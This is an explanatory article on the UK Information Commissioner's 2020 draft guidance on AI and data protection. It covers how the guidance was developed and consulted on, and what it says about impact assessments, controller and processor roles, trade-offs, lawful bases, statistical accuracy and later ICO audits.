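# The UK Information Commissioner's 2020 draft guidance on the AI auditing framework

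## How the draft was written, consulted on and finalised

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the United Kingdom's regulator for data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people. On 19 February 2020 it published a 105-page draft, *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, for public comment. The draft covered how that law applies to organisations that build or use artificial intelligence, and much of it came from blog posts that ICO staff had written during 2019. The consultation closed on 1 May, and the ICO issued a revised text on 30 July 2020 as *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*. A later edition is still in use.

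### The law behind the draft

In 2020, the rules came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law, and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. A domestic version, the UK GDPR, replaced the EU law in the UK in January 2021. Both the GDPR and the Act concern personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The GDPR sets seven principles for handling it: lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation; accuracy; storage limitation; security; and accountability. AI is hard to reconcile with several of these. In *AI and Data Protection*, a paper from the law firm Slaughter and May, Sumroy and Donovan (2019) point to its tendency to collect all available data, reuse it for new purposes and produce results that are hard to explain.

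An organisation's legal duties depend on its role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A developer that trains a model on personal data is a controller for that training. Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or the organisation's legitimate interests. Special category data, which includes information on health, race and religion, also needs a condition under Article 9.

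Before an organisation begins processing that is likely to put people at high risk, it must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written account of the processing, its risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the ICO before it starts. Extra rules cover solely automated decisions, which a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. Article 22, as it stood in 2020, allowed such decisions to have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application, only if they were necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

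### From a strategy to a series of blog posts

The ICO had published a report on big data, AI and machine learning in 2014 and updated it in 2017. Its technology strategy for 2018 to 2021 then made AI, big data and machine learning one of three priorities, alongside cybersecurity and the tracking of people across websites and devices (Mondaq, *ICO publishes technology strategy for 2018–2021*).

The ICO appointed Reuben Binns as its first postdoctoral research fellow in AI in November 2018, according to ITPro's *ICO seeks expert input on AI regulation*. Binns was a computer scientist at Oxford with degrees in philosophy and a doctorate in computer science and law. His main task was to develop a framework for "auditing algorithms", according to ITPro's *ICO appoints in-house expert to investigate AI effect on data privacy*. IAPP's *Reuben Binns named ICO's first postdoctoral research fellow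 in AI* reports that he had two years to do it.

The project opened to the public on 18 March 2019 with *A call for participation* by McDougall (2019), the ICO's executive director for technology policy and innovation. He described the framework first of all as a method for auditing AI applications, which would later lead to guidance for organisations. He asked data scientists, app developers and companies for their views "at the very start of our thinking", and promised a formal consultation paper by January 2020 and a final framework by the spring.

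About a week later, *An overview of the Auditing Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Binns and Gallo, 2019) divided the framework into two components. The first, governance and accountability, covered the measures an organisation must have in place to comply with the law. The second was a set of eight risk areas specific to AI, which Sumroy and Donovan list in full.

Posts on these areas appeared between April and October 2019. Binns and Gallo began with *Automated Decision Making*, which discussed when human review is meaningful enough to keep a decision from counting as solely automated. In July they wrote about trade-offs, such as when a more accurate system needs more personal data. Each post described a risk, suggested controls and invited comments. McDougall closed the series in October with *AI Auditing Framework Call for Input*, which listed eleven topics. Ten fall under the eight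 risk areas, and the eleventh, on DPIAs, belonged to governance and went into part one of the draft.

| Risk area in 2019 | Blog posts | Place in the February 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and transparency in profiling | Human bias and discrimination; explaining decisions | Part two, with most of the matter on explanations in separate guidance |
| Accuracy | Accuracy of outputs and performance measures | Part two |
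| Fully automated decisions | Meaningful human review; the right to human intervention | Part four |
| Security and cyber risk | Known security risks; privacy attacks on models | Part three |
| Trade-offs | Trade-offs | Part one |
| Data minimisation and purpose limitation | Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques | Part three for minimisation, part two for purposes |
| Exercise of rights | Exercise of rights | Part four |
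| Wider public interests, such as freedom of speech | None | A passage on DPIAs in part one |

Slaughter and May's *Auditing your AI* (2020) noted the new layout and found most of the same points in it. The four parts are organised around the principles and rights of data protection law, whereas the eight areas had mostly followed the problems that AI raises. The new arrangement gave full sections to choosing a lawful basis and to dividing roles between controllers and processors, neither of which had had its own post. Coverage of freedom of expression shrank to a single example, a system that blocks content after analysing its creator's personal data. Parts of McDougall's October post went into the draft almost word for word, including the warning that senior managers cannot delegate these issues to data scientists or engineers.

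### What the ICO put out for comment

By February 2020 the framework had two outputs: a set of tools and procedures for the ICO's own investigation and assurance teams, and guidance for organisations. The ICO consulted only on the guidance. The project had begun as a way to audit algorithms, but its first large public document was advice on how to comply with data protection law. Several of the later complaints stem from that shift.

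The ICO wrote the draft for two audiences. One was people who work on compliance: data protection officers (who advise an organisation on its duties and monitor how it meets them), general counsel, risk managers and the ICO's own auditors. The other was technologists, including machine learning developers, data scientists and cybersecurity managers. The draft mainly covered machine learning, which the ICO defined as using computational techniques to build statistical models, typically from large quantities of data, that can classify or predict. The ICO noted that insurers had made statistical predictions about people since the nineteenth century, and said the guidance would be relevant to anyone who uses statistical models to make such predictions, whether or not they call it AI.

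The draft takes a risk-based approach. For each area, it describes the risks, how AI may make them more likely or more harmful, and measures an organisation could take. Tables at the end of the sections list risks and controls. The ICO warned that a risk-based approach does not allow organisations to ignore the law where risks are low, and that an organisation may have to abandon a project if it cannot sufficiently reduce the risks. It did not present its list of measures as exhaustive, because many controls depend on context.

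The ICO left freedom of information and general principles of AI ethics out of the draft, although it accepted that ethics and data protection overlap. It covered ordinary data protection questions only where AI makes them harder. It mostly left the question of how to explain AI decisions to the people they affect for separate guidance, which it was preparing with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. That guidance appeared in May 2020.

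The draft was not a statutory code. An organisation that ignored a good-practice recommendation would face no penalty so long as it found another way to comply with the law. Reed Smith (2020), a law firm, contrasted this status with that of other recent ICO publications and called the draft the regulator's first substantial consolidated publication on AI. That description is a little generous, given that the 2017 big data report ran to 99 pages. The ICO (2020) made a narrower claim on its consultation page, describing the draft as its first guidance with a broad focus on managing several different AI risks, together with governance. The ICO also wrote there that the guidance "will shape how the ICO will regulate in this space", so even an organisation that lawfully departed from the advice could expect the regulator to have it in mind.

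### The consultation and its figures

The ICO (2020) used a short questionnaire to ask whether the draft was clear, whether information was easy to find, whether the risk statements and examples of controls were useful, and whether each section was too detailed, too vague or just right. Respondents could stay anonymous, and the ICO promised not to use their answers for regulatory action. Binns presented the draft in a webinar on 26 February. The ICO moved the deadline from 1 April to 1 May because of the coronavirus pandemic.

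The ICO received 65 responses, of which 48 followed the survey and 17 were separate documents. According to its summary, 20 came from the private sector, 2 from the public sector, 1 from the third sector (charities and similar bodies), 6 from individuals and 6 from others. The ICO did not know the sector of the remaining 30 because of the way it had run the survey.

On the general questions, 33 respondents found the draft clear and 15 did not. Information was easy to locate for 27 and not for 18, and 3 gave no answer. Respondents were most positive about the controls, which 40 called useful, while 9 disagreed. They were more divided on the individual sections.

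| Section of the draft | Just right | Too vague | Too detailed | No response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About this guidance | 32 | 11 | 5 | – | 48 |
| Accountability and governance | 22 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 49 |
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | 21 | 20 | 7 | 2 | 50 |
| Security and data minimisation | 27 | 14 | 5 | 2 | 48 |
| Individual rights | 25 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 49 |

The totals vary between 48 and 50, although only 48 people or organisations followed the survey, and the ICO does not explain the difference. This matters little compared with the other limits of the sample. Respondents were self-selected, the sector of almost half is unknown, and two responses cannot represent the public sector. If one respondent had answered "too vague" instead of "just right" on lawfulness, the order of the two answers would have changed. A single response can also represent a large membership.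 One came from techUK, the technology trade body that published *ICO launches new AI and data protection guidance* (2020).

The figures cannot measure what British organisations thought of the draft, but they fairly consistently suggest that its critics wanted more detail. In every section, more than twice as many people found the text too vague as found it too detailed. In the sections on accountability and on lawfulness, fewer than half of those counted chose "just right". The ICO described the response overall as "generally positive", which is fair for the general questions but less so for these two sections.

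### Objections to the document as a whole

Some respondents doubted that the ICO had the power to audit algorithms. The ICO answered that the Data Protection Act 2018 allows it to carry out various auditing and investigation activities, and that it believes these include, in some cases, recovering and analysing AI systems. It did not cite a section of the Act. The ICO's later *AI draft audit report template* relies on section 129, which covers audits by consent and so does not settle whether the ICO could audit an organisation that refuses. In the current edition of the guidance, *About this guidance* still lists recovering AI systems among the things the ICO's teams may do.

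Respondents also complained that they could not tell whether the draft was an interpretation of the law, a collection of best practice or both, and they found it odd that ICO staff would assess compliance against best practice. The ICO conceded that it could have been clearer. In the July text it used "must" for legal obligations and "should" for good practice, and the current edition keeps the distinction. This was probably the most useful general change, because compliance officers could now separate duties from advice in each sentence. It only partly answers the worry about audits. The draft said that the ICO's auditors would "utilise this guidance". Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on AI* describes the final version as saying that they use it to inform their statutory audit functions. The wording is softer, but an organisation under audit would still be wise to be ready to explain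 why it had not followed any particular "should".

Some respondents also criticised the definition of AI because they thought it included systems that nobody would ordinarily call AI. The ICO conceded little, replying that neither the GDPR nor the 2018 Act defines the term, so no legal obligation depends on its exact scope. That is legally correct, because a simple regression model that scores loan applicants uses personal data whatever its owner calls it. The definition's breadth becomes a practical problem only where the guidance attaches a consequence to the label, as the draft did when it treated every use of AI on personal data as requiring a DPIA.

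Lastly, some readers wanted to know which passages they would need a technical colleague to interpret. The ICO added a glossary and began each part with a note on its intended readers.

### Two outside assessments

Two academic reviews assessed the whole draft. In *A Review of the UK-ICO's Draft Guidance on the AI Auditing Framework*, a 2020 workshop paper from University College London, Kazim and Koshiyama considered it a significant milestone towards standard forms of AI governance, mainly because it combined technical measures, such as assessments of a system's impact, with organisational ones, such as human oversight. They asked for largely practical changes: an executive summary, a glossary, case studies, report templates, and a clearer statement of who the "decision-makers" in the text are and what each must do.

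Kazim and Koshiyama also found the technical coverage too narrow. The draft concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and on classification, in which it sorts cases into categories. They asked for guidance on unsupervised learning (finding patterns in unlabelled data) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), and for measures suited to systems that forecast a quantity. They also objected that the draft leaves out freedom of information yet discusses explanations, which they thought belonged under that heading. This criticism is weaker, because freedom of information law concerns records that public authorities hold, whereas a person's claim to an explanation of an automated decision comes from the GDPR. Their larger doubt was whether rights designed for personal data match the harms that AI can do, or whether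 the framework itself needs adapting. That is harder to dismiss, but the ICO could not have settled it in guidance, which can only interpret existing law.

The Horizon digital economy institute at the University of Nottingham was less satisfied. In *Response to ICO consultation on the draft AI auditing framework guidance*, McAuley, Koene and Chen (2020) answered "no" when asked if the draft was clear. They wrote that the draft's title implied a text about auditing AI systems, but the content was overwhelmingly about showing compliance with data protection law. They found no formal structure for an audit, and suggested organising the text by audience, type of risk or the stages of development at which an audit could take place. They also wanted the draft to separate problems specific to AI from those common to all IT systems, and to use shorter headings, because the long questions used as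 headings made the contents page hard to use. They did find the controls useful, and thought two of the four main parts were pitched at about the right level.

McAuley and colleagues' form is also a reason to treat the survey figures with caution. They ticked "too detailed" for the introduction, but in the comment beneath it they asked for more clarity about the intended readers rather than less detail.

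### Publication in July 2020

The final text appeared on 30 July, some months after the spring date that McDougall had first announced. In *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection*, McDougall, by now a deputy commissioner, presented it as the result of two years of research and consultation by Binns and the ICO's AI team, and promised to keep revising it as the technology changed. Computer Weekly's article of the same title reported that the final text was 80 pages long, 25 fewer than the draft. The framework now had a third planned output, a toolkit to help organisations audit their own systems, which partly provides what the Nottingham group had found lacking.

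Slaughter and May found that the final guidance largely kept the structure of the draft, and noted that the ICO still described it as "foundational", with more tools and updates to follow. It still had no statutory force. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, wrote in her foreword that the underlying questions for even the most complex AI project are much the same as for any new project, such as whether the organisation uses data fairly, lawfully and transparently and keeps it secure. The ICO also changed the title to *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which describes the contents more accurately than the old title and does not mention auditing. Its summary of responses gives no reason for the change.

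## Accountability: impact assessments, responsibility, trade-offs and audits

Accountability, the last of the GDPR's seven principles, makes an organisation responsible for complying with the other six and for being able to show that it does. The ICO devoted the first part of the draft to it. An organisation using AI had to assess how its system might affect people, establish which company was responsible for each use of the data, and justify its design choices in writing. The ICO wrote that a "zero tolerance" approach to risk was unrealistic and that the law did not require one.

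### Impact assessments

Organisations were to do most of this work in the DPIA. The ICO wanted them to begin one at the earliest stage of a project by describing what data the system would use, where it came from, how many people it concerned and how far those people would expect such a use. For AI, the description also had to cover any margins of error that might make the processing unfair, and the role of humans in decisions. Because complex models are hard to describe, the ICO suggested keeping two versions, a technical one for specialists and a plainer one explaining how the system's results related to the personal data it used. The plainer version would help organisations consult the people affected, or their representatives, which they were to do unless they had a good reason not to.

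The organisation next had to assess necessity and proportionality. This meant showing that it could not achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way, and weighing its interest in using AI against the possible harm to people, including harm from bias or inaccuracy. If the system would replace or assist human judgement, the ICO suggested comparing its accuracy with that of human judgement. The organisation then gave each risk a score or level for likelihood and severity, and looked for ways to reduce it, such as collecting less data or letting people opt out. It recorded its data protection officer's opinion, any remaining risk and whether that risk meant it had to consult the ICO. The DPIA remained a "live" document after it was finished, to be reopened if, for example, the population changed or people altered their behaviour in response to the system.

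As part of its necessity test, the draft required a "proven ability" to fulfil a specific purpose. This was awkward because a team that starts its DPIA at the earliest stage often has no working system to prove this with. In the current edition, the ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* replaces this requirement with evidence of a problem and a reasoned argument that AI is a sensible solution, which a team can supply before it builds anything.

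Respondents objected more to the rule on when a DPIA was compulsory. The draft said organisations were "legally required" to complete one if they used AI to process personal data, because AI was on the ICO's list of processing likely to result in high risk. Critics said this misread the legal test of high risk. For example, a program that sorts a small firm's invoices by supplier may use machine learning and handle a few names with little risk to anyone.

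The ICO accepted that not every use of AI meets the legal test for requiring a DPIA, but maintained that the "vast majority" do. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) reported the same wording in the July text. Organisations would have to judge each case and document their reasons if they concluded that the risk was not high. The concession corrected the ICO's statement of the law but did not save most organisations much work, since a firm that wants to skip the DPIA must still examine the risks well enough to defend its decision.

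The current edition gives more help with that judgement by listing three situations in which the law always requires a DPIA: extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, large-scale use of special category data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places. In March 2023 the ICO also expanded its advice on what a DPIA should contain. An organisation should now record which less risky alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. It should also consider harms of allocation, such as a recruitment system favouring men for jobs, and harms of representation, such as an image system attaching a racist label to someone's holiday photograph.

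### Who is responsible for what

One company may train an AI model, another host it and a third use it on customers. The ICO advised them to separate the work into distinct processing operations and identify who decided the purpose and essential means of each. This depended on what happened in practice, whatever the contract said, and the same company could be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

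Under the draft, an organisation was likely to be a controller if it chose the source of the training data, what the model would predict, the broad type of algorithm, the features (the pieces of information the model uses), the balance between false positives and false negatives, or how to test and update the model. A processor could choose the programming language and code libraries, the format in which to store data and models, and ways to save computing power.

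The ICO applied these lists to three kinds of business. The simplest was a cloud provider that rents out computing power and machine learning tools. Its clients choose the data, set the main parameters and test the models, so they are controllers and the provider is a processor, even though it designs the tools. If the provider uses its clients' data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

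A company that sells predictions can be a controller for some processing and a processor for the rest. If it trains a model to recognise objects and lets clients send in images for classification, it is probably the controller for the training, while each client is more likely to be the controller for the classification of its own images, with the company as its processor. But the ICO warned that the company might become a joint controller of the classification if clients could not adjust the balance of errors or add and remove features. In another of the draft's examples, a recruitment consultant scores applicants for clients and keeps the applicants' data to improve the scoring model. The consultant is a controller for that second use and needs its own lawful basis. The client must also agree to disclose the data for that use, because a processor may act only on the controller's instructions.

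When a customer buys a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer is responsible for the training. Once the customer has installed the model and the developer no longer handles personal data, the customer is the controller for whatever it does with the model. The ICO expected buyers to check how the developer had designed the system, because buying a product did not relieve them of their own duty to comply.

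Some respondents thought the draft had assigned to controllers several activities that a processor could carry out. The ICO did not record which ones, but the choice of algorithm may have been among them. A shop that hires a specialist to predict which customers will leave may not mind whether the specialist uses a decision tree or a neural network. Under the draft's list, making that choice could make the specialist a controller, with a controller's full legal duties.

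In reply, the ICO brought the section closer to its general guidance on controllers and processors. It said the allocation of roles raised policy questions, especially in cloud computing, which it would work on with government and revisit when it revised its cloud guidance in 2021. The current edition still reads as though that review were yet to come. It firmly lists general decisions that controllers make, such as whose data to collect and how long to keep it, but mentions AI-specific decisions only as questions for future work. The ICO kept the cloud and prediction cases but dropped the warning about joint control. It also added a case in which a provider remains a processor because it keeps each client's model completely separate. These changes removed some doubtful rules, but the guidance is now less definite than the draft about the role of a supplier that designs models for clients.

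### Trade-offs and competing interests

The draft's discussion of trade-offs began with the fact that more data usually makes a model more accurate, but more data about more people increases the risk to them. The ICO also noted that equalising a credit model's results for men and women may increase its total errors, that the most accurate models may be the hardest to explain, and that explanations can reveal personal data or trade secrets. It thought the risk to trade secrets quite low, though some respondents felt it had underplayed this risk. The ICO did not assume that these aims always conflict. If a model performs badly for a minority because its training data included few examples of them, more data about that group could make it both more accurate and more equal, though with some loss of privacy for the group.

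Organisations were to identify such tensions when they designed or bought a system, look for affordable technical ways to reduce them, and give the final decision to someone with clear authority, subject to independent approval. They had to record their reasons to an "auditable standard" and review the decision regularly. For example, a company considering a CV-screening tool that needed a great deal of information about each candidate had to decide whether it could justify collecting that much. If it could not, it had to either ask the vendor to change the tool or find another vendor.

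To help managers choose, the ICO suggested plotting possible designs on a graph, with statistical accuracy on one axis and privacy on the other. The best designs lie along a curve that economists call a production-possibility frontier, where getting more of one good always means giving up some of the other. An organisation could measure accuracy fairly precisely, but its estimate of privacy would be rougher, based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data and how easily it identified people.

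The figures below are invented to show how the method works, with both scores out of 100.

| Design | Accuracy | Privacy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 30 | – |
| B | 90 | 50 | 2 points less accuracy, 20 more privacy |
| C | 82 | 68 | 8 points less accuracy, 18 more privacy |
| D | 76 | 80 | 6 points less accuracy, 12 more privacy |

Design A scores 2 points higher than B on accuracy but 20 points lower on privacy, a loss of 10 points for every point gained. Further down the table, each extra point of accuracy means losing only about 2 points of privacy. An organisation that preferred A to B would therefore have to explain why the last two points of accuracy were worth losing so much privacy. Managers could also set minimum scores. If the minimums were 85 for accuracy and 60 for privacy, A and B would fail on privacy and C and D on accuracy, so the organisation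 should deploy none of them. In such a case, the ICO advised organisations to look for other methods or data, reformulate the problem or give up on using AI for it.

The weak point is the privacy score. If a second assessor gave B 60 instead of 50, B would pass both tests and the organisation could go ahead, even though the system had not changed. Several respondents doubted that the draft's mathematical solutions would be practical in a real organisation. The ICO agreed that they were less helpful than it had thought and removed the worked example "to avoid confusion". It kept a short discussion of mathematical techniques, including differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person, but warned that they are hard to put into practice.

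The ICO also came to think the word "trade-offs" misleading, because it could imply that an organisation may give up one legal obligation to meet another. If a design collects data that the organisation cannot justify, no gain in accuracy makes it lawful. The balance is a matter of judgement only between lawful designs. The draft had made this point more than once, but it had also told organisations to halt a system if they could not reach an appropriate trade-off between "two or multiple data protection requirements", which suggested the opposite. In the current edition, they must instead find "a balance that ensures compliance with data protection requirements". The ICO put "competing interests" in the section's heading but kept using "trade-offs" in most of the text beneath it.

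Respondents had asked for more examples of the conflicts that compliance staff were likely to face. The ICO moved its existing examples to other parts of the guidance. Law360's *How to comply with new UK guidance on AI privacy* described the examples in the July text as "fairly limited" and said the expected level of detail in the records was unclear. The graph was falsely precise, but it had given managers a simple way to rule out a design before they were swayed by its accuracy, and the ICO did not replace it with anything similar.

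### From control tables to a toolkit

The draft's risk and control tables turned this advice into checks an organisation could carry out. The trade-offs table began with the risk that poor analysis leads to a system that puts one criterion ahead of a more important one. Under "preventative" controls, the ICO listed documenting the model's purpose and most important criteria, having management sign off that specification, and reviewing several models before approving one. The "detective" control was to repeat the analysis periodically with data gathered since deployment. The "corrective" controls were to choose a more appropriate model, with a thorough justification, and to retrain the developers.

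In the invented example, managers who had signed a specification with a privacy floor of 60 would find it hard to approve design A later on the strength of its accuracy. A review after a year might show that design A's accuracy had fallen from 92 to 88, below that of the more private design B, and the managers would then have to reconsider the choice. Other entries were more generic. For example, the table on lawful bases also listed training and retraining developers, although a lawyer might easily be the one who made the mistake.

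The ICO seems to have removed the tables in July 2020, although respondents had liked the controls. In the draft, it had offered the tables as a way for organisations to audit their own systems. It planned to replace them with a toolkit, which Slaughter and May described in September as soon to be released. The current chapter on accountability contains no tables.

The toolkit took almost two more years to reach its first full version. Halford's *The ICO launches an AI and data protection risk toolkit* (2022) dates the alpha version to March 2021, the beta to July 2021 and version 1.0 to May 2022. The ICO used its *AI and data protection risk mitigation and management toolkit feedback form* to ask early users which risk statements and practical steps they would change, add or remove. According to UKAuthority's *ICO launches AI risk toolkit*, the beta paired statements of risk with suggested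 good practice and drew on the 2020 guidance and the guide to explaining AI decisions.

The finished version is a downloadable, editable spreadsheet, as UKAuthority's *ICO unveils AI data protection risk toolkit* reported, so organisations can fill it in as a record of their own assessment. At the launch, Ahmed Razek, the ICO's principal technology adviser for AI, called the public sector a key stakeholder in promoting it. The ICO still offers the spreadsheet on its *AI and data protection risk toolkit* page.

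The ICO's own auditors have a set of controls similar to the draft's, and the ICO published a guide to its AI audits in 2022. *Governance and accountability in AI*, part of the ICO's audit framework, pairs each control measure with the risk of neglecting it. One measure, documenting the system's purpose and most important criteria in a DPIA, is very close to the first control in the draft's table on trade-offs. Audit sheets that the ICO released under freedom of information law include separate entries for organisations that buy AI systems. They also recommend outside reviews because internal audits alone can miss problems.

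### Audits of recruitment tools and police forces

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited consenting companies that develop or provide AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates. Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools* notes that the ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* says the auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted every recommendation at least in part.

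The auditors found good practice in several areas, but also too little testing for accuracy and unnecessary collection of data. BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) describes tools that inferred a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment* reports that several providers had classed themselves as processors when they were controllers, and that other contracts left the division of roles vague. The 2020 draft had used a recruitment business to illustrate how a supplier becomes a controller. The audits suggest that the unresolved question of controller and processor roles, which the ICO postponed in July 2020, was causing breaches of the law, though firmer guidance might not have prevented the mistake.

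The most recent published exercise concerned facial recognition in policing. Live systems compare the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, while retrospective systems compare a stored image with a database. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as the ICO's Emily Keaney warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Police work comes under a separate part of the Data Protection Act 2018, but the ICO had written most of the draft to apply to that part too.

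The ICO (2025) announced the first of these audits, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025. Essex and Leicestershire followed, and the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) listed West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester as the last two. The auditors adapted their scope to each force. In Leicestershire, which was not using live facial recognition at the time, they examined retrospective facial recognition.

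The ICO published its overall findings on 18 August 2026. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them in full or in part. The March update had named six forces, but the ICO may have counted the joint audit of South Wales and Gwent once. The forces met the expected standards in some areas, but the ICO judged compliance "inconsistent overall". It wanted clearer senior oversight, better training, and staff who understood their roles. Forces also needed fuller records of what personal information they used, where it came from and with whom they shared it. For retrospective searches, they had to obtain images from appropriate sources and delete them when no longer necessary. They also had to check that their systems were accurate and reduce the risk of bias.

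The total of 107 combines compliance failures with suggestions for best practice, so it is not a count of legal breaches. Respondents in 2020 had worried about the same mixture. Most of the areas for improvement concern how a force manages facial recognition, and even on accuracy the ICO demanded that forces carry out their own checks. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police had already carried out such checks, identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, and paused its live deployments before the auditors arrived. The ICO was still working with the force on those problems in March 2026.

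## Lawfulness and fairness: lawful bases, statistical accuracy and discrimination

The second part of the draft applied the GDPR's first principle, lawfulness, fairness and transparency, to AI. Lawfulness meant choosing a lawful basis. Fairness meant that any system used to infer things about people had to be accurate enough, avoid discrimination and respect their reasonable expectations. The draft left transparency mostly to the separate guidance on explanations.

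### Lawful bases for training and for use

The ICO advised organisations to treat training a system and using it as separate purposes, because the circumstances and risks differ. A developer may train a facial recognition system to recognise faces, while its customers use it to prevent crime, check identities or tag friends on a social network. Each of those uses may need its own lawful basis. Training may also not directly affect the people in the data, whereas the finished system may refuse them a loan, which brings in the stricter rules on solely automated decisions. An organisation had to choose its basis before it started processing data and tell people what it was, and could not switch later without good reason.

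Consent suits an organisation that deals directly with the people concerned. It must be specific and informed, which is harder to achieve the more the organisation wants to do with the data. People must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, so a service that relies on consent to personalise content needs a way to stop personalising it for any individual user who withdraws.

The contract basis covers processing that is objectively necessary to provide a service, or to take steps a person has requested before entering a contract, such as calculating a quote. It rarely covers training, because the system could usually produce the quote equally well without training on that customer's data. The March 2023 revision, the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023), adds that models learn from such large datasets that one person's data should make a negligible difference.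 The developer could not train the system if it left out every customer's data, but the contract basis depends on what each individual's contract requires, so training usually needs another lawful basis.

Vital interests can justify using AI to diagnose an unconscious patient from a brain scan, but are very unlikely to justify training the system, since training rarely saves the people whose scans it uses. Public authorities may be able to rely on their official tasks as a lawful basis. The ICO's example of a legal obligation was detecting money laundering under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002.

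Respondents asked for more detail on legal obligation as a lawful basis. In July 2020 the ICO added that an organisation may have a legal duty to audit its AI system, and that the audit can include testing how the system performs on different kinds of people. The duty can serve as the lawful basis for the test, but not for any other use of the same data. The organisation must be able to point to the legal provision or official guidance that sets out the duty.

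Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis, and the ICO thought it could support both training and use. Under what the ICO called the three-part test, an organisation must identify a legitimate interest, which may be commercial, show that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and balance it against the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned. A developer relying on legitimate interests can experiment with many variables but has to justify each type of data it collects, and the "mere possibility" that some data might improve a prediction is not enough.

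This creates a difficulty for early research, when a developer may not yet know what it will build. When a respondent raised this, the ICO answered that legitimate interests may still be appropriate at that stage. It recommended that developers review their assessment, or find a different basis, as their purposes become more specific. The answer is practical, but it allows the assessment to be vaguest when a developer may already be collecting a great deal of data.

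### The current position on training data

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, made this a much larger question because its developers gather much of their training data by web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. In January 2024 the ICO opened a series of consultations on generative AI, starting with the lawful basis for scraping, and published its conclusions on 12 December 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*.

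The ICO's *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* concludes that, on current practices, legitimate interests is the only lawful basis available. Consent is unlikely to work because the developer has no direct relationship with the people whose data it scrapes, and because honouring a withdrawal of consent could require expensive retraining. The developer also has no contract with those people, no law requires it to scrape their data, and training does not protect anyone's life. Relying on public task would require a basis in law or an official role.

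The developer still has to pass the three-part test. On necessity, the ICO initially thought that most generative AI training probably needed scraped data. The creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers, who sometimes collect it openly from the people concerned. The ICO accepted that the question was unsettled and now expects developers to show why other sources would not work. On the balancing test, it described scraping as high-risk and "invisible", since people seldom know that it has happened. A developer that explains too little for people to exercise their rights will probably struggle to pass. It must also provide evidence of the benefits it claims, because innovation alone is not enough. The ICO noted that many developers fell short of basic transparency duties, and it did not find that developers in general meet the test's conditions.

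In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten large developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed their practices or committed to changing them after it examined how they handle personal data. Heaton (2026) writes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the commitments include clearer explanations of how the developers use personal information in training.

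Earlier that year, on 5 February, a seventh lawful basis, recognised legitimate interest, had come into force under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) stresses that it is distinct from the ordinary legitimate interests basis. An organisation can rely on it without carrying out the balancing test, but only for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime, responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people. The new basis may help an organisation that uses AI to detect fraud, but training a commercial model is not on the list, so a developer that scrapes the web still has to meet the full three-part test.

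### Statistical accuracy

In data protection law, accuracy means that personal data must not be incorrect or misleading about a matter of fact. In machine learning, it means how often a system gives the right answer, which the ICO called "statistical accuracy" to avoid confusion. A system does not have to be right every time to comply with the law, because many of its outputs are guesses about a person rather than statements of fact. The ICO told organisations to label these guesses in their records and note which system and data had produced them. A person affected by a wrong guess could ask the organisation to add information that contradicts it.

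The ICO addressed statistical accuracy under the fairness principle, because a lender may correctly label an applicant as "predicted to default" and still treat her unfairly if the system is usually wrong. The system had to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the organisation had to allow for possible errors in any decision based on it.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system performs. If 90% of the emails reaching an inbox are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, but no genuine message gets through. The ICO recommended two other measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of emails labelled as spam that are spam. If nine of every ten emails the filter labels as spam are spam, its precision is 90%. Recall is the share of all spam that the filter finds. If 10 of 100 emails are spam and it catches seven, its recall is 70%. A filter tuned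 to catch more spam will often block more genuine emails too, so raising recall may lower precision.

A useless spam filter can still score well on both precision and recall. If 90 of 100 emails are spam and the filter labels all 100 as spam, its precision is 90% and its recall is 100%. Its failure appears only in the false positives, because it blocks all ten genuine emails. The ICO also told organisations to consider how false positives and false negatives would each affect people, which was better advice. In its example of a system that filters CVs, a false positive wastes an interview, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job.

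Some predictions cannot be checked against a reliable right answer. Doctors can eventually establish whether a tumour was malignant, but whether a social media post is offensive is a matter of opinion. A system that scores well at identifying offensive posts may only be reproducing the average view of the people who labelled its training data. The ICO wanted organisations to make this clear in their records.

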